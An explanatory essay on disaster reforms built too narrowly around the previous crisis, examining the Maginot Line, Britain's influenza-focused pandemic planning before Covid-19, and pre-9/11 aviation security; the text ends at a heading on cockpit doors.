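# Preparing for the Last Disaster: Reforms That Fit the Previous Crisis Too Narrowly

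## What it means to prepare for the last disaster

Preparing for the last disaster means building defences against an event that has just happened without considering other dangers. After a shipwreck, a banking crisis or an epidemic, governments pass laws, regulators write rules and companies change their procedures. Sometimes the next disaster is different, and the new defences do little against it. Critics have accused reformers of preparing for the past with Britain's influenza plan after Covid-19 arrived, with aviation security after 9/11 and with bank regulation after the financial crisis of 2008.

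The accusation comes from an older saying about the military, that generals always fight the last war. The oldest version listed in *Proverb Origin* (O'Toole, 2026) is from November 1919, when the British journalist Robert Blatchford wrote that the ordinary statesman or military man "always prepares for the last war". Over the next fourteen years, other writers said the same of visiting European statesmen, naval experts and military correspondents before generals became the usual target. By the 1940s, people were also saying that economists fight the last depression (Popik, *Generals always fight the last war” (“Economists fight the last depression”)*).

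The saying is shaky as a general rule. *Fighting The Last War, and the Next One*, an October 2001 essay in American Heritage, argues that the last war is a good guide as long as weapons change slowly. Marlborough and Wellington became famous by fighting the last war very well, and the habit became a notorious blunder only in the past century and a half, when weapons and tactics changed fast. *Fighting the Last War*, a 2025 post on the blog Naval Gazing, objects more bluntly that military planners have argued constantly since about the 1880s about how the next war will differ, and that the lesson they draw from the last one is often never to do anything like it again.

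### Narrow reforms and three ways they fail

A narrow reform protects only if the next event closely resembles the triggering disaster, meaning the event that prompted the reform. Any reform relies on certain features of that disaster, such as its cause, place, route or speed. The more of those features the next event has to share before the reform helps, the narrower the reform. Reformers also choose which features to work from. In Stars and Stripes' *Army planners make predictable mistakes, historian says*, the military historian Brian Linn asks of armies, "What version of the last war are they preparing to fight?" Similarly, two honest inquiries into the same shipwreck could focus on different features, one on steering and the other on lifeboats.

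Suppose a river floods a town, and the town builds a wall along the bank as high as the water came. The wall is a good defence against the same flood, but it can still fail the town in three ways.

- It leaves a different hazard uncovered. A fire breaks out, and the wall is no help. It does no harm either, though the town may have spent money on it that would have bought fire engines.
- It moves the risk elsewhere. The next flood comes, the wall holds, and the water goes over the opposite bank into the neighbours' houses. This is displacement. It is sharpest where an opponent is looking for the weak spot, since a burglar or a speculator can choose a target and a river cannot.
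- It creates a new hazard. Heavy rain falls on the town itself, the wall stops the water from draining into the river, and the streets flood from the inside.

People often call all of these "fighting the last war", but they call for different responses. If the wall doesn't stop fires, the town should keep it and buy fire engines. If the wall moves the water, someone has to add up the damage on both banks, and the wall may still do more good than harm. There is a reason to alter or remove the wall only when it causes flooding itself. One reform can fail in more than one of these ways, and the standard example arguably did.

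### The Maginot Line

The Maginot Line was a belt of forts that France built along its eastern border in the 1930s and named after André Maginot, the war minister who pushed for it. In the popular story, French generals who remembered the trenches of the First World War built a larger, more comfortable version of them, and in May 1940 the German army went round the end of it. The name has come to mean an expensive defence that does nothing.

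France built the Maginot Line for a more limited purpose than that story assumes. The army relied on conscripts and reservists, who needed time to assemble, and a sudden German attack might come before they were ready. Ng explains in *The Twenty Years Armistice and the “Mechanical Force”* that the forts were meant to screen mobilisation. They were also meant to let fewer men hold more ground, so that the best divisions could fight elsewhere. Men were scarce because First World War deaths, and the births they prevented, had cut the recruitment classes of 1936 to 1940 to almost half their normal size. The strongest forts ran from Longuyon, opposite Luxembourg, to Lauterbourg on the Rhine. French planners expected these forts to divert a German attack through Belgium, where they planned to meet it outside France, so they left that flank open partly on purpose.

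The steering partly worked. On 10 May 1940 German forces crossed the Dutch, Belgian and Luxembourg frontiers, and the French commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, sent the best Allied troops into Belgium and the Netherlands to meet them. The main German thrust came further south, through the hilly forest of the Ardennes. On 13 May German infantry crossed the river Meuse at three places, including the French town of Sedan. The tanks then drove to the Channel and cut off the armies in Belgium. The historian Kevin Passmore writes in *What Was The Maginot Line?* that the high command thought forest and river made the Sedan area safe, and had built fortifications there only to delay an enemy until reinforcements came.

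So the attack that decided the campaign did not go through the main forts, though some of the line did fall. La Ferté, a small and weak fort at its north-western end, fell in May, and on 14 June six German divisions attacked further east, between Saint-Avold and Puttelange, and forced the French back. A German staff officer, F. W. von Mellenthin, later wrote that ordinary infantry had breached the defences "in a few hours", and The National Interest's *The Maginot Line* (2019), an opinion piece, uses his account to argue that the line was weak even where it was strongest. But Mellenthin was on the winning side, recalling a battle fought after France had already lost its best armies, so his account is weak evidence of how the forts would have stood up in May with a whole army behind them. Other forts held out until the armistice. Plaques at Schoenenbourg, a large fort, record that its garrison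 was handed over on 1 July "without having been defeated", as Karine Varley reports in History Today's *‘The Maginot Line’ by Kevin Passmore review*.

Passmore mainly disputes the idea of a "Maginot mentality", a national habit of hiding behind concrete. The fatal move of 1940 was the advance into Belgium, which in his account owed much to a rejection of defensiveness, although the Maginot Line's importance within the army's structures hampered it. The forts also did not deprive the rest of the army of resources. Ng puts their cost at about 5.3 billion francs, compared with rearmament programmes of 14 billion approved in 1936 and 12 billion in 1938, and counts some 4,100 French tanks in 1940 against about 2,500 German ones.

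### Four questions for every case

If even the standard example is this tangled, the accusation needs a test before anyone accepts it in other cases. Four questions do most of the work:

1. Was the later event foreseeable, in writing, when the reform was made?
2. Did the reform prevent a repeat of the triggering disaster?
3. Did it make the later event worse, or only fail to help?
4. Is there another explanation, such as underfunding or repeal?

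Foreseeability has to be judged from documents written at the time of the reform, because after a disaster many people remember having expected it. Taittinger, a member of the French parliament's army committee, toured the Ardennes front in March 1940 and called the defences around Sedan "rudimentary, not to say embryonic". His report, quoted in Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector*, went to Gamelin and to the war minister, Édouard Daladier, on 21 March, seven weeks before the attack. The report reflects badly on the two men who received it, but not on the decision to build the forts, which parliament had funded in January 1930. Missing a danger at the start is a separate fault from failing to adjust after a good warning later. French expectations were also more accurate than the outcome suggests. The German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, quoted in Air Force Magazine's *The Fall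 of France* (2018), points out that the first three drafts of the German plan, written between October 1939 and January 1940, put the main attack in Belgium.

Reformers set out to prevent a repeat of the last disaster, and critics often overlook that goal. France feared another sudden invasion across its eastern border before its army was ready. In September 1939 the Maginot Line covered the mobilisation as intended, and History Today gives Passmore's verdict that it blocked the easiest routes to Paris, Alsace and Nice. In May 1940 Germany left only a holding force opposite the main forts. This is decent evidence that the line deterred a frontal attack, but German planners might have preferred to go through Belgium anyway, as they had in 1914.

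The Maginot Line did harm by drawing in troops that France needed elsewhere. France kept about 36 divisions, roughly a third of its force, behind the line in Alsace and Lorraine, opposite 19 German ones. The Critic's *Was the Maginot line really such a failure?*, another review of Passmore's book, repeats his finding that the line was not in the wrong place and that the army did not think it invulnerable, but that it had too many men in it. Ng describes how, when the Germans attacked La Ferté as a diversion, the French command took heavy tanks away from Sedan to relieve the fort, while German armour about ten miles to the north was close to breaking out. The fault lay at least as much in how commanders used the forts as in the decision to build them.

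A reform can look too narrow when something else caused the failure. A legislature may cut the budget for a sound defence or repeal half of a rule before the next crisis, and the resulting failure is then evidence about the cut or the repeal. Underfunding played some part in France's defeat. After Belgium declared itself neutral in 1936, French governments publicly backed a continuous barrier along the frontier but did not commit the money for it. Other causes were larger. Passmore, as Varley summarises him, attributes the defeat to Allied weakness in the air, poor communications and the failure to locate the German forces. Ng gives most weight to the decision to post three of the army's worst divisions in the Ardennes, where the main attack came. The Maginot Line is still open to some criticism, but these explanations leave little support for the popular case against it.

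### Hindsight and the disasters that never came

Two habits of mind make these questions harder to answer. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event more predictable after it has happened than it was before. Taittinger's report seems prophetic today because readers know what happened at Sedan, but Gamelin read it among many other papers. French intelligence collected signs of an Ardennes attack, including a report of 13 March 1940 about bridging equipment, but other reports pointed to Switzerland or the Balkans. Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail* describes the signals as ambiguous and adds that intelligence services tend to sift information until it fits what they already believe.

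Recollections are even weaker evidence. In *Le désastre de mai 1940*, an officer's testimony, Marty recalls an order in late April to study a German invasion with its main effort at Sedan, and he calls such an attack entirely logical. He may well have thought so then, but he was writing after the event and could only guess why his superiors had ordered the study. Judging any warning fairly requires knowing how many equally confident warnings pointed elsewhere and proved wrong.

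The other problem is selection, because people remember the reforms that failed and forget the disasters that reforms prevented. In a hypothetical set of a hundred narrow reforms, eighty later face a repeat of the disaster that prompted them and stop it, while twenty face something different and fail. The eighty successes attract almost no attention because prevented disasters are rarely news. A writer who collects the well-known cases will find the twenty failures and may conclude that narrow reforms always fail, although four out of five worked. Estimating the real proportion would require a list of reforms drawn up before anyone knew what came next, but the well-known cases were chosen afterward.

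People can also make the opposite error and give a reform too much credit. Twenty years without a repeat of the disaster does not prove that the reform worked, since such disasters may be rare anyway. Better evidence comes from attempts that the defence stopped, or from similar places that went without it.

A story's fame also depends on who finds it useful. According to The Critic, the leaders of the Vichy regime, which governed France after the defeat, never blamed the Maginot Line, but the followers of Charles de Gaulle did. De Gaulle had argued before the war for a mobile army. His supporters linked the forts to defeatism and later used them as a symbol of the parliamentary system he had replaced.

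## Britain's influenza plan and Covid-19

When Covid-19 reached Britain in early 2020, the government's only national strategy for pandemics dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Ministers abandoned it as the virus spread, and in March they ordered people to stay at home, a measure officials had never planned for. By the end of 2023 the country had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid-19, according to The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*.

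The popular criticism is that officials prepared for the wrong disease. Most of the evidence on this comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry with legal powers to obtain documents and sworn testimony. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), its July 2024 report on the years before the pandemic, largely upholds the criticism. The inquiry's chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, also found that officials had planned to manage the deaths from a pandemic but had given little thought to preventing them, a fault that had little to do with the choice of disease.

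### From swine flu to the 2011 strategy

The disaster that prompted the reforms was the 2009 swine flu pandemic, caused by a new H1N1 influenza virus. Most people who caught it had a fairly minor illness, and Britain left many of its stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment unused. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response for the government, reported in July 2010 that it had been "proportionate and effective". She added that a more severe virus would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner. She was also uneasy about the government's "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible scenario used to represent a whole risk in planning, because people could mistake it for a prediction.

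The Department of Health published its influenza strategy in November 2011. Hine's leading recommendation had been that ministers should decide early in a pandemic how to keep their response in proportion to the danger, and the department made proportionality one of its three principles, along with precaution and flexibility. Hallett does not object to those aims, but she criticises the department for barely explaining how to apply them. Its table of responses to mild, moderate and severe outbreaks was too vague to use and described what to expect more than what to do.

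The 2009 swine flu pandemic shaped expectations, but the strategy's numbers did not come from it, since the department planned for a far worse pandemic. The BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* traces the problem back to swine flu, and Hallett writes that the mild outbreak "lulled" governments into a false sense of security. Some evidence of this came in 2016, when the evaluators of a national influenza exercise found that officials were relying on their collective memory of 2009 instead of the written plans.

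Nobody revised the strategy before Covid-19 arrived, although three successive health secretaries were responsible for it. Officials noted in November 2018 that it needed a "refresh", and a year later they noted this again and allowed six months for the work. Hallett concludes that the refresh would have been a minor update that left the main flaws in place. Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer until 2019, told the Inquiry that it would have helped to go back to first principles and ask, for instance, whether the government should let influenza pass through the population. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services but had adopted the same strategy.

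### Two scenarios and the gap between them

The strategy relied on national risk assessments by the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office. The secretariat chose one reasonable worst-case scenario for each group of risks. It had only two scenarios for infectious diseases in people, an influenza pandemic and a limited outbreak of some other emerging disease.

Officials built both scenarios from past events, and the influenza scenario drew on several. In the 2014 assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has released, they cite the experience and mathematical analysis of the 20th century's influenza pandemics. In a briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, officials put the chance of a pandemic at 3% in any year because there had been three in the 20th century. That compounds to about 26% over ten years.

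For every other emerging disease, officials relied on a single event, the 2002 to 2003 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease. Britain had 368 suspected cases, one confirmed infection and no deaths. In February 2013 an expert committee advised the Department of Health that another emerging disease of this kind was likely, but that nobody could yet estimate its likelihood or impact more precisely. Hallett calls it a significant error that the department, despite this advice, based its scenario on SARS alone.

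She sets the figures from three successive assessments side by side.

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: people ill | Other emerging disease: deaths | Other emerging disease: people ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

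In the 2019 row, influenza kills 4,100 times as many people as any other new disease, though the other disease is deadlier for a person who catches it, with one death for every ten people ill, against one in forty for influenza. Influenza's higher death toll comes entirely from its wider spread. The table had no row for a new virus, such as Covid-19, that was not influenza but spread as widely.

The two death tolls also rest on different assumptions. Officials calculated the influenza figure as if nobody would do anything to stop the virus because, they wrote, the effect of countermeasures was hard to predict. For the other disease, they assumed in the 2019 assessment that basic contact tracing, which means finding the people a patient may have infected and keeping them apart from others, would bring the outbreak under control. Hallett infers from the similar totals that officials had assumed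 the same in 2014 and 2016. So the table compares an uncontrolled influenza epidemic with an outbreak that contact tracing has contained. A minister comparing the two would reasonably have concluded that diseases other than influenza stay small. But the figure of 200 deaths depended on tracers keeping up with the outbreak, and Britain could trace contacts only on a small scale.

### Coping with 837,500 deaths

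The strategy's planning assumptions were that half the population would develop symptoms and that, without effective treatment, 2.5% of those people would die. Hallett applies them to the 2020 population of about 67 million:

- 67,000,000 × 0.5 = 33,500,000 people with symptoms
- 33,500,000 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths

The same method gives the official total for 2019, since 2.5% of 32.8 million is 820,000. In the 2014 and 2016 assessments, up to 4% of people with symptoms could need a hospital bed, and a quarter of those could need critical care. For 33.5 million people, that means up to 1.34 million hospital patients, 335,000 of them in critical care.

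In the 2016 assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry has released, officials warned that very high illness and very high death rates were unlikely to occur together, and that combining the two could mislead. They still recommended the resulting total as a guide for planning. The strategy set a lower figure for local services, which were to be able to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in three weeks. That would mean 5,000 to 7,500 extra deaths a day at the peak.

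The strategy itself uses the phrase "cope with". The department wrote that it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new virus in the country where it appeared or on arrival in Britain. It expected local measures to slow the spread to have very limited or partial success, and said they could not be relied on to buy time. In a pandemic the government would encourage healthy people to carry on with their normal lives and would rely on voluntary compliance with its advice, using legal compulsion only as a last resort. Hancock told the Inquiry that this was deliberate policy, which ministers had reaffirmed in 2017.

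The strategy therefore had little on mitigation (delaying and lowering the peak of an epidemic so that hospitals can manage) and nothing on suppression (cutting transmission enough that the epidemic shrinks). Hancock called this a "flawed doctrine" and said it was a much bigger error than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. As Hallett points out, he had been responsible for the strategy since 2018, and he has an interest in blaming a doctrine he inherited. But his argument is sound. If officials had added a pandemic coronavirus to the risk assessment and kept the same doctrine, they would have worked out how many people it might kill and prepared to manage those deaths.

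John Edmunds, an epidemic modeller, blamed the planning scenario for the doctrine. A death toll calculated on the assumption that nobody intervenes gives officials a reason to build whatever helps after people fall ill, such as mortuary space and rules for deciding which patients to treat first, but no reason to build testing laboratories, because the toll in the assessment stays at 820,000 however many laboratories the country has. Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer during the pandemic, told the Inquiry that he half agreed. He said the government had not thought enough about how to stop a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19, but that it also needed a practical plan in case everything else failed.

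The country lacked several things when Covid-19 arrived:

- Testing at scale. In January 2017 Public Health England, the national public health agency, acknowledged that it might run short of laboratory capacity in a future outbreak. Its chief executive told the Inquiry that before Covid-19 it had taken no steps to expand that capacity quickly.
- Contact tracing at scale. Health officials had set up a tracing system after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, but only for a handful of cases.
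- Places and rules for isolation. Four new centres for dangerous airborne diseases had two beds each, eight in all.
- Any plan for lockdown or for paying for it. George Osborne, chancellor until 2016, said that the Treasury had done no planning for keeping the whole population at home for months.

Britain knew how to do some of these things on a small scale. During the Ebola epidemic, health officials screened travellers at the four airports where more than 97% of the relevant passengers arrived, and they traced the contacts of anyone infected. Britain had three cases and no onward spread. Hallett thinks that if the same officials had planned for both rare dangerous diseases and pandemics, they could have designed routine methods for Ebola that staff could scale up.

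The SARS scenario also had less planning behind it than ministers had reason to believe. Between 2008 and 2019, officials repeatedly wrote in the risk assessments that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When the Inquiry asked for the plan, the government did not produce one. The only documents found were interim plans by public health agencies, one from 2003 for SARS and one from 2014 for Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which is also caused by a coronavirus. Hallett is not satisfied that a national plan ever existed.

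### What the exercises showed

Officials had rehearsed for coronaviruses. Hallett lists thirteen key exercises between 2003 and 2018, of which six simulated pandemic influenza and five simulated SARS or MERS. The exercises produced fairly good advice, but officials did not use most of it.

In June 2003, after Britain's first SARS case, participants in Exercise Shipshape raised contact tracing, quarantine, health checks at the border, protective equipment and spare hospital capacity. Northern Ireland held its own SARS exercise that December, and participants concluded that how to prevent the initial spread needed more discussion. In 2005, six years before the 2011 strategy, staff of the Health Protection Agency published the lessons of the epidemic, including that countries with large outbreaks had controlled SARS by tracing, quarantine and voluntary isolation at home, without a rapid test,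 a vaccine or an effective treatment.

Exercise Alice, in February 2016, came closest to Covid-19. The scenario began with three MERS patients in hospital and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people, and discussed using hotels to isolate people. The exercise produced twelve actions, including a plan to scale up testing, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. Nobody took responsibility for them. The department's most senior official told the Inquiry that it had partly carried out some of the actions, but it never finished the paper on South Korea or the planning for quarantine. The body that represents English councils, which would have had to carry out much of any quarantine, did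 not learn until 2022 that Alice had taken place.

Alice simulated an outbreak much smaller than a pandemic. Exercise Cygnus, held over three days in October 2016 with more than 950 participants, simulated an influenza pandemic. The organisers set it in the seventh week of the pandemic, when up to half the population was ill or about to be and 200,000 to 400,000 extra people would die. Because the virus had already spread everywhere, participants could practise coping with it but not stopping it. Nobody in the health department or Public Health England then put the results of Alice and Cygnus together and asked how Britain might slow a new disease as unfamiliar as MERS and as widespread as influenza.

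The Exercise Cygnus Report concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. This weakens the argument that the 2011 strategy's only fault was preparing for the wrong disease, because Britain was not ready for severe influenza either. No severe influenza pandemic has since tested that conclusion.

Ministers came close to widening the plan a few months later. In February 2017 a sub-committee of the National Security Council agreed that officials should work with scenarios for various kinds of pandemic, consider asking people in non-essential jobs to stay at home, and look at more radical ways to control transmission. The government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to follow up Cygnus, but officials left all three items out of its work plan. In August 2017 the head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, Katharine Hammond, warned the national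 security adviser that the health department had not committed enough resources to the programme. The sub-committee never met again. The board went a year without meeting, from November 2018 to November 2019, and next met on 23 January 2020.

Neglect and limited resources explain part of the failure, and a better planning scenario would not necessarily have fixed them. Officials who left the actions from Exercise Alice unfinished might have left a coronavirus plan unfinished too. Hancock told the Inquiry that the readiness board's existence had reassured him. The influenza plan probably did its most direct harm in this way, by letting ministers believe someone was dealing with the problem. Ministers dropped the plan, so it could hardly have misdirected the response for long.

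### The case for the planners

Officials had good reasons for putting influenza first. Experts throughout the Western world advised that it was the greatest large-scale threat to health, and Hallett accepts that it was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk. A government that could plan for only one pandemic scenario would have been right to choose influenza.

The 2011 strategy was also meant to work beyond influenza. The department wrote in it that health services could adapt the plans to other infectious diseases, such as SARS, and that planning should cover more than the worst case. Officials summed up the idea as "ready for flu, ready for anything". This partly worked. *COVID*, a commentary on the Inquiry's hearings, finds some truth in the claim that Britain planned for the wrong disease but calls it an incomplete picture. In February 2020 planners used the lessons of Cygnus and other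 exercises to draw up a new reasonable worst case, in which 80% of the population caught the virus and half of those infected had symptoms. The resulting 40% of the population with symptoms was close to the 50% in the influenza plan, so the old calculations were easy to adapt, but mass testing could not carry over because the old plan never included it.

Hammond defended the reliance on one pandemic scenario, telling the Inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. The British system used risk assessment to identify what the country would need, and depended on adapting those resources quickly in an emergency. She said that using several pandemic scenarios would have taken too much work and that her secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity". A senior Treasury official made a similar point about drafting economic plans for every contingency.

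Several witnesses and government departments went further and called Covid-19 a black swan, meaning a catastrophe so far outside experience that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it.

### Was a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable?

Hallett rejects the argument that the pandemic was an unforeseeable "black swan". After SARS and MERS, she writes, another coronavirus outbreak on a pandemic scale was foreseeable, and the health department and the secretariat made a fundamental error by leaving it out of the risk assessments. Because hindsight can bias this judgment, documents from before 2020 are a better test of what was foreseeable.

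In 2003 Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at the Public Health Laboratory Service, warned against assuming that SARS was unlikely to return or that doctors could control another outbreak. He asked for laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds. The committee that advised on the SARS scenario in 2013 said it could not put limits on the impact. In 2017 the World Health Organization put SARS and MERS on its list of diseases that urgently needed research, and in 2018 it added "Disease X" for an unknown germ that might cause the next pandemic.

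The list is weaker evidence than it looks because it did not rank threats by likelihood. The World Health Organization drew it up to find gaps in research and left out influenza because vaccines for it already existed. None of these documents predicted a coronavirus pandemic around 2020, but they did support the more modest claim that a new disease other than influenza might spread worldwide. The British assessments had no scenario for that.

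The failure to revise the strategy is harder to excuse than the original choice. In November 2011 officials had only one coronavirus epidemic to go on, SARS, and health workers had stopped it. A strategy that dealt only with influenza was defensible then, though SARS had already shown that tracing and isolation sometimes work. Scientists identified MERS in 2012. By the time of the 2016 assessment, South Korea had had a large MERS outbreak and Britain had held a MERS exercise. By 2019 the World Health Organization had published both versions of its list.

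Hammond's point about capacity is fair, but Britain's gap was small. Planners could have filled most of it by adding one scenario, in which a new respiratory virus other than influenza spread at pandemic scale, with an estimate of the deaths with and without measures to slow it. That estimate would have given the Treasury and the health department a reason to work out the cost of mass testing before they needed it. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the national risk assessment for the government in 2021, advised using a range of scenarios for every risk, and Whitty and three other senior scientists told the Inquiry that they agreed.

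In Recommendation 3, Hallett asks the four governments of the UK to move away from single reasonable worst-case scenarios. They should assess a wider range of scenarios for each risk, consider how to prevent an emergency as well as how to handle it, and work out how risks combine. They should also consider long-term risks, the effects on vulnerable people, and what the country can do. She adds that planners should give less weight to likelihood, because rare events can be catastrophic. That advice is harder to follow than the rest, because there are far more unlikely catastrophes than any government can prepare for, and planners with a fixed budget still need some way to choose among them.

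The Inquiry and the officials disagree less about practical preparations than their exchanges suggest. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser in 2020, said that nobody can keep a specific response ready for every eventuality, but that some general capabilities are useful in most of them. Hammond also wanted adaptable capabilities. The two sides disagree about whether one scenario can reveal which capabilities a country lacks, and the British experience suggests that it cannot.

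South Korea and Taiwan had also prepared for their last disaster, and this helped them. After MERS, South Korea built spare isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing fast. Taiwan drew on its experience of SARS. Both found and isolated Covid-19 cases early in 2020. Their reforms worked partly because the next disease resembled the last one, which neither government could have known. Hallett's account of both countries rests mainly on a statement by Jeremy Hunt, the health secretary from 2012 to 2018, and it does not separate the effect of preparation from the effects of geography or early border closures. The account does show that large-scale tracing and testing were practical before 2020, which British planners had doubted.

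### What Britain has changed since 2020

Officials began to widen the planning before the Inquiry reported. In July 2021 the government replaced the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board with a Pandemic Diseases Capabilities Board, which covers all kinds of pandemic. In April 2022 the new board noted that the risk assessment still did not cover the dangers of countermeasures, although economic output had fallen by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of lockdown. The 2022 national risk assessment has more general scenarios for pandemics and emerging diseases. In 2024 Hallett welcomed the change but thought it unfinished, and she found no sign that officials had dealt with risks that set off other risks.

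The next large step was a national exercise, which Hallett had recommended holding at least every three years (Scottish Government, 2026). Exercise Pegasus took place on three days in September and October 2025. Ministers described it beforehand as the largest pandemic simulation in British history, with every government department taking part, in a statement republished by Parallel Parliament (2025). The three days covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of a disease. This corrected the most obvious defect of Cygnus, since participants this time faced the virus before it had spread everywhere.

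A later statement on Parallel Parliament describes the disease in the exercise as a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or sudden paralysis of the limbs. They are neither influenza viruses nor coronaviruses, so the choice is decent evidence that the organisers were trying not to rehearse Covid-19 again.

They did use a single disease, though. In the UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), ministers answered that concern by stating that the lessons would apply across a range of diseases and ways of spreading. Officials had said much the same about the influenza strategy. The claim may be truer this time, but nobody can check it using only one scenario.

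In 2026 the UK government replaced its 2011 strategy with the *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which draws on the lessons of Covid-19, the Inquiry and the early findings of Pegasus. For England, it aims to build capabilities up to 2030 and prepare for different scenarios. The strategy comes with about £1 billion for health protection, according to HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy*, an article for managers of hospital buildings.

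Much of what the new strategy would fund is what Britain suffered most for lacking in 2020. National Health Executive, a trade magazine, reports plans for mass testing and contact tracing services and for larger stocks of the chemicals and laboratory equipment that early testing requires. These will help against many diseases, but less against one that people pass on before tracers can reach them. The 2011 strategy's view that some influenza viruses cannot be contained may yet prove correct, and Whitty's point about needing a plan for when all else fails also applies to the new strategy.

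Other parts are broader, including the government's intention to draft an All Pandemic Hazards Bill, which would give ministers legal options for different germs before an outbreak. In 2020 they had to write the lockdown rules as they went. A law that suits several kinds of disease should still be useful if the next one spreads by touch or through food, in which case closing offices might do little good.

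So the new approach does not look fitted to Covid-19 in the way that the SARS scenario was fitted to SARS. The more serious doubt is whether the government will turn it into working arrangements. The UK government says the strategy is not a plan for responding to a pandemic and does not set out who would do what. Marsh's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*, written for the board of NHS England before the exercise, reported that work on a separate response plan was under way. Seventeen of the regional groups that coordinate emergency services took part in a warm-up exercise in 2025, and their feedback included complaints of inconsistent guidance and limited resources, according to The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium*.

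In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the last phase of Pegasus, on recovery, would follow in the summer, with a report in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Publishing the findings would be a change from Alice, which most of the people who needed its lessons had never heard of. But government officials had the lessons of Alice and Cygnus for more than three years before Covid-19 and did not finish the work.

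## Defences against hijacking after 9/11

On 11 September 2001, nineteen al-Qaeda members hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed after its passengers fought back. Nearly 3,000 people died. The United States rebuilt its aviation security over the next two years, and critics soon accused it of guarding against that one attack while leaving other targets open.

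Some of the new measures were too narrowly fitted to the 9/11 attacks, while others responded to older plots. The reinforced cockpit door was probably the best of the new measures, but it also helped a pilot kill 149 other people in 2015.

### What screeners looked for before 2001

American aviation security in 2001 consisted largely of responses to earlier attacks. Garvey (2003), in *Statement of Jane Garvey*, described them to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the September 11 attacks. She had run the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator, from 1997 to 2002. In the 1960s and 1970s hijackers repeatedly diverted flights to Cuba, and after two extremely violent hijackings in 1972 airports installed metal detectors and X-ray machines. In 1987 a sacked airline employee used his staff credentials to avoid screening, killed a former supervisor on board and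 made the plane crash. Airports then tightened their control of staff access. The next year a bomb in a checked bag destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people, and in 1990 Congress directed the use of machines that detect explosives.

After Lockerbie, officials worried mainly about bombs. According to the 9/11 Commission's final report (2004), the FAA reasoned that nobody had hijacked a domestic flight for a decade, that planes seemed more vulnerable to explosives than to guns, and that bombs killed more people than hijackings did. In 1995 police in the Philippines uncovered a plot to bomb as many as twelve American airliners at almost the same time, which seemed to confirm this view. These were good reasons for an official with a limited budget to focus on bombs before 2001.

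The focus on bombs weakened even the measures that might have caught a hijacker. From 1998 the FAA required airlines to use a computer program that picked out riskier passengers. Airlines then had to check those passengers' hold luggage for explosives, or keep it off the plane until the passengers had boarded, but they did not have to search the passengers themselves. The 9/11 Commission staff's *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks* reports that the program picked out nine of the nineteen hijackers. Four of them had checked no bags, so their selection had no effect. Until the late 1990s, selected passengers had also faced a search of their hand luggage. The FAA dropped this search because of worries about discrimination and delays, and because it thought the main danger was a bomber who did not intend to die.

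Checkpoint staff had set the metal detectors to find guns and large knives. The airlines' guide for screeners allowed blades shorter than four inches, so a screener who found a short pocket knife on one of the hijackers would have had to give it back. In 1993 officials had considered banning all knives, but small ones were hard to detect, and more sensitive machines would have stopped many more innocent people and lengthened the queues. At Dulles airport, outside Washington, three of the hijackers set off an alarm, and screeners let them through after a further check.

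Cathal Flynn, the FAA's head of security until 2000, thought the hijackers probably chose blades because they expected checkpoints to find guns (*Statement of Cathal L. Flynn*, 2004). If he was right, the reform of the 1970s was still working against guns, as intended, but did not cover the weapon the hijackers chose.

Flight crews were the last line of defence, and under the industry's "Common Strategy" they were to cooperate with hijackers rather than try to overpower them, land as soon as possible and play for time. Decades of experience supported this, because the longer a hijacking lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully. Hijackers usually wanted asylum or the release of prisoners, and an FAA official told the staff who compiled the 9/11 Commission's *The Four Flights* that "suicide wasn't in the game plan". The 9/11 hijackers also began with threats and reassuring announcements,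 so the crews had no reason to depart from their training.

The FAA's security office had considered suicide hijackings since at least March 1998. In a presentation to airlines and airports in 2000 and early 2001, it discounted the danger because "fortunately, we have no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction". The FAA also had information that associates of Osama bin Laden were interested in using an aircraft as a weapon. But the 9/11 Commission's staff found no sign that anyone there had credible, specific intelligence of a plot to do this in the United States.

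The danger had been written down as one possibility among many. Garvey quotes Brian Jenkins, a terrorism specialist at the RAND Corporation, who argued that anyone can imagine more attacks than a security system can stop. She adds that the difficulty is deciding where to spend limited money. Katharine Hammond defended British pandemic planning in much the same way, and a similar answer applies. The FAA did not need to predict the attacks of 2001 to ask what a crew should do if hijackers had no wish to land. Its training material gave no guidance even for hijackers who turned violent.

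### The cockpit door

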